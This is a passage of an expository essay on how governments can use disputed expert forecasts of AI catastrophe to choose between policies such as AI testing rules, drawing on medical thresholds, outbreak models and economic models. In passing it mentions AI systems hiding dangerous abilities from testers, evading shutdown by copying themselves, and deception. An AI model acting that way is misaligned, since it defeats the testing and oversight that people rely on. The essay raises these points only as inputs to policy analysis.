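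A difference of a tenth of a percentage point matters for some options and not for others. Suppose such an outbreak would cost $1,000bn and a safeguard would remove a quarter of the risk. The safeguard would save an expected $0.75bn a year if the annual risk is 0.3%, and $0.5bn if it is 0.2%. If the safeguard costs $0.6bn a year, it is worth buying only at the higher estimate, so the trial reversed the median forecaster's advice. If it costs $0.1bn a year, it is worth buying at either estimate, so the trial made no difference.

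### Why "the risk if the rule passes" is the wrong question

One question in the adversarial collaboration was whether, by 2030, the US government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, which is the policy in the running example. The concerned group's median forecast was 80% and the sceptics' was 10%. But the answer didn't change either group's median forecast of catastrophe, which stayed at 21% for the concerned group and 0.10% for the sceptics. An official might conclude that both groups thought testing useless.

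The forecasts can't support that conclusion. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants estimated the overall risk in a world where the event had happened, without isolating the event's effect. Governments may pass a testing law because AI has become alarming. Suppose an expert thinks that a law would pass mainly in a world where the risk without it was 16%, and that it would cut that risk by a quarter, to 12%. If her estimate before she knows whether the law will pass is also 12%, learning that it has passed doesn't change her forecast, even though she believes the law works.

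Officials can avoid this by specifying the circumstances in the question: "Suppose the government adopts the rule next January, for reasons unrelated to any new evidence of danger." The 2025 biorisk study partly did so by asking experts to assume the same AI abilities with and without the safeguards.

LEAP's recent questions are less useful for choosing a rule. Its 2026 survey on major risks compared slow with rapid AI progress, which shows how much of the danger depends on the pace of the technology but not what reporting or testing would achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covers potential benefits such as longer lives. Officials need those forecasts too, because a rule that delayed the benefits would do harm beyond the expense of compliance.

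### Using the reasons

Experts' reasons can suggest what to ask next. Koçak and colleagues studied arguments made on podcasts and found that the dispute over existential risk is mostly about forecasts and causes. They compared the AI researcher Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people cannot control superintelligent AI in the long run. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, while Yampolskiy thinks people may not get a second chance.

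The disagreement about recovery affects the choice between reporting and testing. A reporting rule lets people learn from the first incidents, so it is much less useful if the first serious incident is the disaster. An official could ask both men how likely it is that a smaller incident would come first, early enough to act on. The disagreement about speed might affect only how soon the rule has to start.

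Koçak and colleagues also found that people on opposite sides often don't contradict each other. They paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers and checked whether one person could hold both. On existential risk, 82% of the pairs conflicted, but on jobs only 37% did. Of the conclusions they examined, 76% relied on at least one premise the speaker left unstated. An official questioning an expert can ask for that premise, which someone analysing a transcript has to infer.

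### How the questioning goes wrong

Vague wording causes trouble even in careful studies. After the Forecasting Research Institute published the adversarial collaboration, a reader asked what "evading shutdown" meant in the study's best question. It could mean that an AI system copies itself onto rented servers, or that it breaks into secured private computing clusters, which is much harder. Two forecasters who agreed about AI could therefore have answered the question differently.

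Unusual question formats can mislead the people who report the answers. LEAP asked its experts to predict what share of the panel would later say that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI in 2030. The average prediction was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It has since corrected the wording, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

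Rushed forecasts can get the direction of an effect wrong. When the concerned participants had ten minutes to consider two escalating AI disasters by 2030, their median forecast of existential catastrophe if those disasters happened was 37%. When they had about an hour and a more carefully worded question, it was 17%, which was lower than their forecast if the disasters did not happen. A warning event can signal danger, but it can also provoke a response that reduces the danger, and a hurried forecaster may consider only one of these possibilities. A reader raised the same objection to a result from the conditional trees project, and the Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question there.

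Experts may also adjust their estimates to get the policy they want. If an expert who favours testing knows that the switching point is 9%, she can say 10% even though she privately puts p at 7%. Officials can make this harder by collecting estimates before anyone calculates the switching points. They can also include some questions that will be answered soon, so that each expert builds up a record. In the Active Site study, the virologists' median prediction for novices with LLMs was 40%, further from the actual 5.2% than the superforecasters' 16%. The samples were small, but the result is a reason to check specialists' forecasts as well as their credentials.

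A small panel gives unstable results. In a group of eleven, the median is one person's answer, and replacing one member can move it across a switching point. But panels can be much larger. One Delphi study, in which experts answer in repeated rounds, had 272 participants.

Consulting more experts doesn't help much if they resemble one another. In the adversarial collaboration, nearly all the sceptics were generalists and all the concerned participants were specialists, so nobody can tell how much of their disagreement came from knowledge of AI and how much from forecasting habits. Both groups also expected to learn a great deal if their own peers changed their minds, which suggests that people within each group rely on much the same evidence. A government that wants to know whether testing works would learn more by adding a few sceptical AI engineers, people who have run safety tests and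 inspectors from another industry than by doubling either group.

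## Finding where a disputed number changes the preferred option

With the experts' estimates in hand, officials can work out which disputed numbers would change their choice. The running example has mostly done this for one number, the baseline risk p. Real experts will also dispute how well testing works and what it costs, so an official needs to check every input:

1. Write down a best estimate for each input, such as the panel's median, and note which option those estimates favour.
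2. Pick one disputed input, hold the others at their best estimates, and solve for the switching point.
3. See whether the experts' range for that input extends to both sides of the switching point. If it does, the dispute is decisive.
4. Once every input has had its turn, change two or more of them together.

Suppose the government is choosing only between doing nothing and the testing rule. Its best estimates, again illustrative, are that p is 6%, that testing removes 25% of the risk and that the rule costs $20bn. The rule would save an expected $15bn, $5bn less than it costs, so doing nothing is the better option on these estimates. The experts all accept that the disaster would cost $1,000bn but dispute the other three inputs.

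| Input | Best estimate | Switching point | Experts' range | Range includes switching point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk (p) | 6% | 8% | 4% to 7.5% | No |
| Effectiveness | 25% | 33.3% | 20% to 30% | No |
| Cost | $20bn | $15bn | $19bn to $25bn | No |

An official who stopped here would conclude that the government should do nothing whoever is right.

### Changing two numbers together

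That conclusion is wrong. If p is 7.5% instead of 6%, the rule saves an expected $18.75bn, which still doesn't cover its cost. If p stays at 6% and testing removes 30% of the risk, the rule saves $18bn, which is also too little. But if p is 7.5% and testing removes 30%, the rule saves $22.5bn and the government should adopt it. (It should do so even if the reporting rule is available, since reporting would gain $1.75bn and testing $2.5bn.)

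This happens because the formula multiplies p by effectiveness. At these costs, the rule's benefits exceed its costs whenever the product is above 2%, so the switching point for p depends on how well testing works. The switching point is 10% if testing removes 20% of the risk, 8% if it removes 25% and 6.7% if it removes 30%.

This can matter even if no single expert holds both views. Suppose one expert thinks that p is 7.5% and testing removes 20% of the risk, while another thinks that p is 4% and testing removes 30%. Both would advise doing nothing. If the first is right about p and the second is right about testing, the government should adopt a rule that neither recommended. That could easily happen if the first studies threats and the second runs safety tests. A minister who asked them only for recommendations would not learn that their combined estimates could justify the rule.

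Some combinations of values are implausible, though. An expert might think p is high because AI models can hide their abilities from testers, and would then also expect effectiveness to be low. Officials should ask whether two extreme values could both be true before giving the pair much weight.

With many inputs, checking every combination by hand is tedious, so analysts usually have a computer draw values at random from each range and count how often each option comes out best. The Stanford economist Charles Jones made 10 million such draws in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) to find the best share of national income to spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. He varied the size of the risk, the share of it that spending could remove, the effectiveness of spending, the value of a life and the time until the danger arrives. In 65% of the draws,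 the best choice was to spend at least 1% of national income, and in 33% it was to spend nothing.

Jones's rough rule for when to spend nothing also multiplies its inputs, which are the effectiveness of spending, the years available and the amount people would pay to be rid of the removable risk. Spending is worthwhile only if the product is above 1. At his central values it is 3. Halving the risk alone, or the effectiveness alone, leaves 1.5, so spending is still worthwhile. Halving both leaves 0.75, so the best choice is to spend nothing. The 33% of draws that favoured spending nothing depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability that spending would be a waste. When he let the risk go as high as 10% instead of 2%, that share fell to 13%.

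### How doctors use switching points

Doctors have had a version of this test for half a century. In 1975 the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a formula for deciding whether to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. Treatment gives a net benefit, B, to a patient who has the disease, and does harm, H, to one who doesn't. If p is now the chance that the patient has the disease, the doctor should treat when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means when

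p > H ÷ (B + H)

If treating a sick patient does nine times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, the switching point is a 10% chance of disease, so two doctors who put the chance at 30% and 70% should both treat.

Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extends the method by adding the option of ordering a diagnostic test first. This creates two switching points. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower point, treat without testing above the upper point, and follow the test result in between.

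Suppose a safe, free test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, and the treatment threshold is still 10%. If a patient has a 5% chance of disease, a positive result raises it to 32% and a negative one lowers it to about 0.6%, so the doctor would treat only after a positive result. If the patient starts at 80%, even a negative result leaves a 31% chance, so the doctor would treat either way and has no reason to order the test. The two switching points are about 1.2% and 50%. They would be closer together if the test were risky.

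The same applies to a government that is deciding whether to pay for a study before it acts.

The medical formula rests on assumptions that rarely hold in AI policy. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list several in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a 1999 commentary on the original paper, including that the patient has at most one illness and that a well-defined, effective treatment exists. They also point out that people are bad at judging probabilities. But they think the method suits public health programmes better than individual patients, and that it is also worth teaching because it can clarify a medical controversy by exposing the points of disagreement.

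### Disputes over values and definitions

The same test works for disagreements about values. Suppose $600bn of the disaster's $1,000bn cost would fall on people in other countries. One official counts the full $1,000bn, so her switching point is 8%. Another counts only the $400bn that would fall at home, so his is 20 ÷ (0.25 × 400), or 20%. If both accept that p is 12%, she values the rule at +$10bn and he values it at −$8bn.

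Their dispute over foreigners' losses changes the preferred option when p is between 8% and 20%. If p is 6%, both would do nothing, so they don't need to settle it. Their values also determine which forecasting disputes matter to them. Whether p is 7% or 9% changes only her choice, and whether it is 15% or 25% changes only his.

A single value can move the switching point a long way. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) calculates the largest one-time chance of human extinction that a society should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. This limit depends on risk aversion, a number that describes how quickly extra consumption stops mattering as people get richer. The limit is 35% when risk aversion is close to 1, 4.9% when it is 2, and 1.9% when it is 3. So two people who agree that the risk is 10% could disagree about whether to develop the technology if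 one sets risk aversion close to 1 and the other sets it at 2.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find an even wider gap with a different model. If AI raises growth to 30% a year and people discount the future at 3% a year, the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is about 45% when risk aversion is 1 and 0.28% when it is 1.5. Economists can estimate risk aversion from how people save and spend, and most estimates are above 1, so this is partly a dispute about facts. But Growiec and Prettner warn that how people spread consumption over time may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept. They also suspect that the few leaders who will decide are unusually willing to take risks.

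Experts can also seem to disagree about a decisive number when they are only defining it differently. Suppose one expert says p is 6% and another says 10%, on either side of the 8% switching point. The official asks what period they have in mind and learns that the first meant the years to 2030 and the second the years to 2035. When both answer for 2030, both say 6%, so the government has no disagreement left to investigate.

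Teams of scientists advising on COVID-19 had almost exactly this problem. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023) asked them how many days workplaces would stay closed under a six-month closure policy. The first answers varied widely because some teams counted from the start of the forecast and others from the first stay-at-home order or the declaration of an emergency. After the organisers fixed the definition in a discussion, every team gave the same answer.

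### Outbreak models that disagreed about the numbers

Projections of the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa varied so much that scientists argued about whether the models were useful. In *Essential information*, Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017) checked whether the differences would have changed what health officials should do. They rewrote 37 published models so that all started with 10 infectious people in a population of 10,000. With no intervention, the projections ranged from 184 cases to 9,887.

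The researchers then tried five measures in each model, assuming that each would change the quantity it targeted by 30%. Safer funerals were the best way to reduce cases in 22 of the 37 models, and reducing transmission in the community was best in ten. Reducing the death rate among patients was best in three, reducing transmission in hospitals in two, and admitting more patients to hospital in none. Reducing community transmission was among the top two measures in 33 models, and safer funerals were in 29.

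Li and colleagues also estimated that knowing which model was right before choosing a measure would have cut the expected number of cases by 11%. Knowing only roughly how large the outbreak would be, which the public argument was about, would have achieved 12% of that reduction. Knowing whether to model hospitals and funerals as separate sources of infection would have achieved 82% of it.

The count overstates the agreement about funerals. Seventeen of the models did not represent hospitals or funerals separately, so the researchers had to estimate the effect of safer funerals in them from the averages of the eight models that represented both. All 17 then favoured funeral measures, while six of those eight favoured community measures. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their choices here may have made the comparison less fair.

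The ranking also depended on the assumption that every measure would have a 30% effect. With a 50% effect for community measures and 30% for the others, community measures were best in 32 models. The 2017 study also ignored costs. A follow-up, *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control* (Li, Ferrari and colleagues, 2019), found that when budgets are tight, questions about carrying out the measures matter as much as questions about the disease.

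Shea and colleagues' COVID-19 study is better evidence, because the modellers built or adapted their own models for one decision. In mid-2020, 16 teams with 17 models considered a typical American county of about 100,000 people that had closed its non-essential workplaces. The options were to stay closed for six months, to reopen when daily cases fell to 5% of their peak, to reopen two weeks after the peak, or to reopen immediately. The teams projected infections, deaths, peak hospital admissions, the chance of a new outbreak and the days of closure. They submitted anonymous projections, discussed them and submitted again.

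The models' projections of infections after immediate reopening varied widely, but every model projected the most infections under that option. The combined projections ranked the four options the same way on all four health measures, with staying closed best and immediate reopening worst. The projected median was 8,527 infections if workplaces stayed closed and 48,100 if they reopened immediately. Individual models sometimes ranked the options differently, especially on the chance of a new outbreak. The researchers looked for a disputed assumption that would change which option was best and found no obvious one.

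The options ranked in exactly the reverse order on days of closure, so the decision depended on how much harm a day of closure does compared with an infection. Staying closed meant 184 days of closure, against a median of 129 for reopening at 5% of the peak, and prevented roughly 7,800 more infections, or about 140 for each extra day. Two officials who trusted the same model could still disagree, because reopening was better only if a day of closure did more harm than about 140 infections.

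In other outbreaks, a single disputed number does determine the best option. *Quantifying the Value of Perfect Information in Emergency Vaccination Campaigns* compared ways of controlling foot-and-mouth disease in livestock under three objectives: shortening the epidemic, culling fewer animals and lowering the cost. The best radius for vaccinating around infected farms depended heavily on how many animals vets could vaccinate each day.

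### How far to trust a switching point

A formula gives an exact switching point even when its inputs are guesses. In the running example, if testing could cost anywhere from $18bn to $22bn, the switching point for p lies between 7.2% and 8.8%. An expert's estimate of 8.5% falls inside that band, so it doesn't settle which option is better. Officials should report the band, but they needn't spend long on cases inside it, since at 8.5% testing is only $1.25bn better than doing nothing at the central cost of $20bn. Shea and colleagues suggest that when two strategies come out close, a decision-maker can give more weight to considerations the models left out.

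Jones's simpler 2023 model uses an extinction risk of either 1% or 2% for each year of using advanced AI, values he calls "completely made up". With risk aversion at 1, a 1% risk means that society should use the technology for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, while a 2% risk means that it should stop at once. Neither result is a forecast. The model is useful for finding the risk at which the advice changes, which is about 1.7% a year on his assumptions. Readers can compare that threshold with whatever evidence exists.

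Omitting an input can distort the result more than estimating one badly. Jones's first limits on acceptable extinction risk counted only the benefit of faster growth. When he assumed that the same AI would also halve ordinary death rates, the limit rose from 4.9% to 29% for risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% for risk aversion of 3. If the rule in the testing example also delayed medical advances worth $10bn, its total cost would be $30bn and the switching point would rise from 8% to 12%, although no expert had changed an estimate. Before calculating anything, officials can ask each expert what the formula omits.

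The outbreak results may not carry over to AI. Epidemiologists have records of past epidemics and a common family of models, and they can check projections against what happened. Shea and colleagues compared their projections with outcomes in 84 similar counties that had kept restrictions, where the median number of deaths was 48 against a projected 73. Nobody has records of past AI catastrophes, and there is no established set of independent models to compare.

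Some researchers have begun to model AI policy, but they often borrow the same numbers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) both start from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027. In that example, an unrestricted race to very advanced AI has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and strict safety regulation cuts it to 40%. The paper on frontier compute states that its numbers "are not estimates". If both models favoured the same policy, an official should not treat them as independent evidence.

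*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports a pattern like the one in the outbreak studies. It compares rules for the pace of AI development under ten assumptions about how safety research works. Requiring developers to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research cut the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, depending on the assumption. Despite that spread, rules that moved computing power into safety research early reduced the risk most consistently. But all ten cases are versions of one model, so they share any mistakes in it.

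Experts will probably also agree less about AI. In the Ebola comparison, the disputes that changed the recommendation were mostly about the structure of the models, not the number of cases. Many AI experts disagree about structure too, as LeCun and Yampolskiy do over whether people could recover from a failure. If an expert objects to the formula itself, the official should ask for a different one and run the test again.

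## Separating disputes over the size of a risk from disputes over whether measures reduce it

The testing rule is worth its cost only if p × effectiveness is above 2%, where p is the probability of the loss and 2% is the rule's cost as a share of that loss. An expert who thinks the danger is huge but that the rule would barely reduce it therefore has little more reason to support the rule than one who sees hardly any danger. People often miss this because they assume that experts who see more danger will want more regulation. The table shows how effective the rule needs to be at different values of p (the numbers are still illustrative).

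| Baseline risk (p) | Effectiveness needed for the rule to pay |
|---|---|
| 2% | 100% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 8% | 25% |
| 12% | 16.7% |
| 40% | 5% |

If p is below 2%, even a rule that removed all of the risk isn't worth $20bn. If p is 40%, a rule breaks even by removing 5% of the risk, so a dispute over whether testing removes 3% or 8% would affect the decision, while one over whether it removes 20% or 50% would not.

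### One verdict for opposite reasons

Suppose three experts advise a minister who is choosing between the testing rule and doing nothing.

| | Pessimist | Optimist | Middle view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk (p) | 40% | 5% | 12% |
| Effectiveness | 4% | 30% | 25% |
| p × effectiveness | 1.6% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Gain from testing ($bn) | −4 | −5 | +10 |
| Advice | Do nothing | Do nothing | Adopt the rule |

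The pessimist might think that a dangerous AI model would hide its abilities from testers. The optimist thinks that tests work fairly well but that there is little for them to find. If the minister asks only for recommendations, she will hear two experts against the rule and one in favour. She may conclude that most of her advisers aren't very worried about AI, even though one of the two opponents, the pessimist, is the most worried of the three.

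Their agreement depends on which options are available. Suppose a much stricter rule would cost $150bn, and both experts think it would remove half the risk. The pessimist would put its net value at +$50bn and the optimist at −$125bn.

The pessimist and the optimist would be persuaded by different evidence. Further research on the size of the risk is unlikely to change the pessimist's mind, because at 4% effectiveness p would have to exceed 50%. But a trial that raised the pessimist's estimate of effectiveness from 4% to 6% would be enough. The optimist would need to think that testing removes more than 40% of the risk, or that p is above 6.7%. Raising the optimist's p from 5% to 7% is probably the easier change.

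Averaging p and effectiveness separately across the two experts would mislead the minister. The pessimist and the optimist have an average p of 22.5% and an average effectiveness of 17%. Multiplying these averages makes the rule appear to gain about $18bn, although both experts think it loses money. Both of the pessimist's numbers come from the same worry about hidden abilities, so officials should multiply each expert's own numbers before combining them. Mixing one expert's p with another's effectiveness makes more sense when the two have studied separate questions, as with the threat specialist and the safety tester in the previous section.

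### When the size of the risk drops out

Governments often have to choose between two measures against the same harm. The difference between their gains is

p × (effectiveness of A − effectiveness of B) × loss − (cost of A − cost of B)

Suppose the alternative to the testing rule is a security rule that makes it harder to steal AI models. It also costs $20bn, but it removes 35% of the risk. When two measures cost the same, the more effective one has the larger net benefit however large or small the risk p is, as long as it isn't zero.

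| Baseline risk (p) | Gain from testing ($bn) | Gain from security ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −12.5 | −9.5 |
| 6% | −5 | +1 |
| 20% | +30 | +50 |

The security rule does better in every row. A government that has already decided to spend $20bn on one of these measures can ignore the argument over p and find out which works better. It still needs an estimate of p to decide whether to spend the money at all, because the security rule pays for itself only if p is above about 5.7%. If the costs differ, the ranking also depends on p, which is why the choice between reporting and testing switches at 9%.

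The causes of a risk can also matter to a decision when its size doesn't. Suppose two experts both put p at 10%, and agree that security would prevent half of the disasters caused by theft and testing would prevent half of those caused by accidents. The first thinks theft accounts for 8 of the 10 percentage points, and the second thinks accidents do. The first values security at +$20bn and testing at −$10bn, while the second values security at −$10bn and testing at +$20bn. They give opposite advice even though they agree about p and about how well each measure works against its target.

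### What 272 experts expected from mitigation

Few surveys collect estimates of risk both with and without new measures. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected both for 24 kinds of AI risk in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Their three-round Delphi study ran between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. Between rounds, participants saw the spread of answers and other people's anonymous reasons, and could revise their answers.

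Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100bn in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

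They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The average chance of catastrophe was lower in the second scenario for all 24 risks, four of which are shown in the table. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design or self-copying, regardless of what leads to the harm, and "competitive dynamics" are races that push developers or states to release unsafe systems.

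| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall (percentage points) | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 | 58% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 7 | 39% |

The last column is the fall divided by the starting figure, which is the formula's measure of effectiveness. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward for the study, may overstate the danger. The share removed has an advantage over the raw probabilities here, because it stays the same if an expert doubles the probability in both scenarios.

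Saeri and colleagues urge caution about the falls, partly because different experts may have imagined different policies. The researchers kept the description of the mitigations short so that a specific figure, such as a percentage of national income, wouldn't anchor people's answers. One expert might therefore have had voluntary codes in mind and another compulsory licensing, so the 44% doesn't describe any particular option a minister could choose. The phrase "cost-effective" is a further problem, because experts had to assume something a government needs to find out.

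A larger risk also has more room to fall. If mitigation removed 45% of every risk, a 20% risk would fall by 9 points and a 10% risk by 4.5, and someone comparing the falls might conclude that mitigation works twice as well on the larger risk. Comparing the share of each risk removed avoids this mistake. The falls for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics are almost the same in points, but the experts expected mitigation to remove a noticeably larger share of the risk from competitive dynamics. Saeri and colleagues mention two other possible reasons for the larger falls, that experts thought those risks easier to reduce or that work on them had already begun. Their design can't separate the three explanations.

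Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask which mitigations would work or what side effects they would have, and they suggest a separate Delphi study on effectiveness. Until somebody does one, the results are more useful for judging the size of the risks than for deciding what to do. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, points out that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most risk management frameworks, and concludes that the world needs much more action. That conclusion follows only if more action would help. One of the experts called the concentration of power perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the companies building AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and technical fixes alone won't easily change that. Saeri and colleagues accept that a catastrophic risk that nobody can mitigate may call for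 a different kind of response, such as restricting the use of AI systems or a moratorium on developing the most advanced ones.

### How little anyone has measured

A government would rather have measurements of effectiveness than experts' guesses. In July 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that more than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from laws to voluntary commitments, but that their real-world effects are rarely measured. Some instruments have no means of measurement, and others count only inputs. The panel said it could not yet draw confident conclusions about their effectiveness because the evidence "remains thin", and it plans a separate brief on how to evaluate them. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's encouraging figures for biological safeguards are expert forecasts.

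Thin evidence widens the range of possible effectiveness but doesn't show that the measures don't work. The panel's finding supports the pessimist's 4% no more than the optimist's 30%. If an official can say only that testing removes between 5% and 40% of the risk, the switching point for p could be anywhere from 5% to 40%, a range that would include many experts' estimates. Another study of p might not help her much, but a study that narrowed the effectiveness range to between 20% and 30% would put the switching point between 6.7% and 10%.

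A rule's effectiveness is hard to measure when the harm is rare. If a rule cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1.5%, the average wait for one would grow from 50 years to 67, and no government can wait that long to see whether its rule works. Counting smaller incidents can mislead, because a reporting rule should lead people to report more incidents even if it makes AI safer. It might be better for one team to train a model to have a dangerous ability and hide it, and for the government to count how often outside testers find it. This would show whether the pessimist is right that testers miss most hidden abilities, though not what share of disasters testing prevents.

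### Jones's case for spending a great deal

Some economists argue that governments should spend heavily even though nobody knows exactly how well the spending would work. Jones starts from the value of about $10m that US government agencies place on a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. He also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP) during the COVID-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

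The calculation also needs to account for how well spending reduces the risk. In Jones's central case, AI brings a single 1% risk of human extinction, which arrives in ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects that share.

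| Assumption changed | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None (central case) | 15.8 |
| The extinction risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3 |
| The extinction risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending could remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9 |
| Spending could remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8 |
| A year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |

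In the last two rows, spending falls below the central 15.8% whether each dollar reduces risk by less or by more. Spending that much isn't worthwhile if each dollar has little effect, while a large effect means that a smaller amount removes most of the removable risk. So two economists could both recommend spending less than Jones's central figure for opposite reasons, and they would probably disagree about what to do if the spending turned out to achieve nothing.

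The argument's weak point is that Jones has no measurement of how effective safety spending is. He picks a central value and then lets it vary between 0% and 99%. But the conclusion doesn't depend on much optimism about effectiveness. A sceptic who accepts his other central values can conclude that spending nothing is best only by believing that spending an entire year of US GDP, roughly $31,000bn, would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk, or about 7.5% of all the risk.

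Jones assumes that spending always reduces the risk, and that the first dollars reduce it most. A sceptic might well doubt this, for reasons that the model leaves out. Some safety work can add to the danger. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad notes that people who worry about extinction have argued against research on deflecting asteroids, because the same technology could steer one towards the Earth. Money may also fail to change what companies do. Jones told Gilson (2026) that AI laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each one reasons that the danger will arrive even if it slows down alone. He suggested a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, and international agreements like those that control nuclear weapons. These policies have different chances of success, so a model with one number for effectiveness can't be used to choose between them.

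Growiec and Prettner reach an even stronger conclusion, that society should pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid extinction by AI, even at the very low estimate of the risk that they attribute to Yann LeCun. But in their comparison the payment eliminates the risk, so their result is an upper limit on what a government should pay for a measure that only reduces it.

### Thorstad's argument that a high risk can lower the value of reducing it

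Jones's central case gives no weight to future generations. Counting even one future generation, as large as today's population, raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Some philosophers count every generation that might ever live, and conclude that reducing the risk of extinction matters astronomically more than almost anything else. Thorstad argues that a higher risk often weakens this argument.

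He starts from a simple model that Toby Ord, another philosopher, developed. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The risk of extinction in each century is always r, and after extinction nothing has any value. Suppose a measure removes a share f of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Surviving is worth v for this century plus whatever follows, and with a constant risk that comes to v ÷ r. So the value of the measure is

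(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 2%. In the formula for the testing rule, a higher risk raises p but lowers the loss by the same factor, because a civilisation that faces a 20% risk every century has a shorter expected future to lose than one that faces 2%. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Taking one point off a 20% risk is worth 0.05 centuries, compared with 0.5 centuries for a 2% risk.

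Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions. If centuries grow steadily in value, so that the hundredth is worth a hundred times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century when the risk is 20%, but 50 times as much as the present century when the risk is 0.2%. If a measure instead cut the risk by a tenth in this century and every future one, it would be worth only five-ninths as much as the present century when the risk is 20%.

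The result changes if the danger is temporary. Many people who worry about extinction think that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will be low. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% a century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the value falls to 3 centuries, and if it lasts 50, to 0.1. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a single weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person has good reason to spend heavily on surviving the weekend, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and may do better to enjoy the remaining time.

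Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly, because if new technology makes this century dangerous, more powerful technology could make later centuries more dangerous. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that technology drives the risk more than consumption does, and that real societies are unlikely to spend as sensibly as the model requires.

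In an online discussion of *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils*, one commenter thought it strange to assume a constant risk, because a larger population spread over more places should be harder to wipe out, and because engineers routinely make failures thousands of times rarer. Thorstad answered that population growth probably would not be enough, and that the risk must fall quickly and keep falling for humanity to have a good chance of surviving indefinitely. Another commenter argued that the surprising claim is that the risk is high now, which Thorstad's opponents already accept, and that once you accept it, a return to low risk is no stranger than centuries of high risk. This commenter partly conceded after others pointed out that the risk might also rise and fall repeatedly.

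Thorstad's opponents also don't need to show that the time of perils is likely. Replying to Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that a very large future population is not vanishingly unlikely. On Thorstad's own numbers, a 1% chance of the case worth 160 centuries adds 1.6 centuries to the measure's expected value, sixteen times its value under constant risk. The far future then matters a good deal, though much less than if the time of perils were certain.

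A more important gap for a government deciding about AI is that Thorstad explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils itself, for example by helping one authority manage the other risks. People who expect this will see the arrival of advanced AI as a short period of danger, while people who expect each new generation of AI systems to bring a new risk will see a long one and care more about whether a safety measure lasts. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends the model to allow for risks that change over time and measures whose effects last for different lengths of time.

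The dispute matters much less to a government that counts only people alive today. A continuing risk of 20% a century is about 0.2% a year. Jones's central case values roughly 30 further years of life for the average American. A 0.2% annual risk would reduce that number by only about 3%, which hardly changes how much he thinks the United States should spend.

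## Comparing policies when experts cannot agree on probabilities

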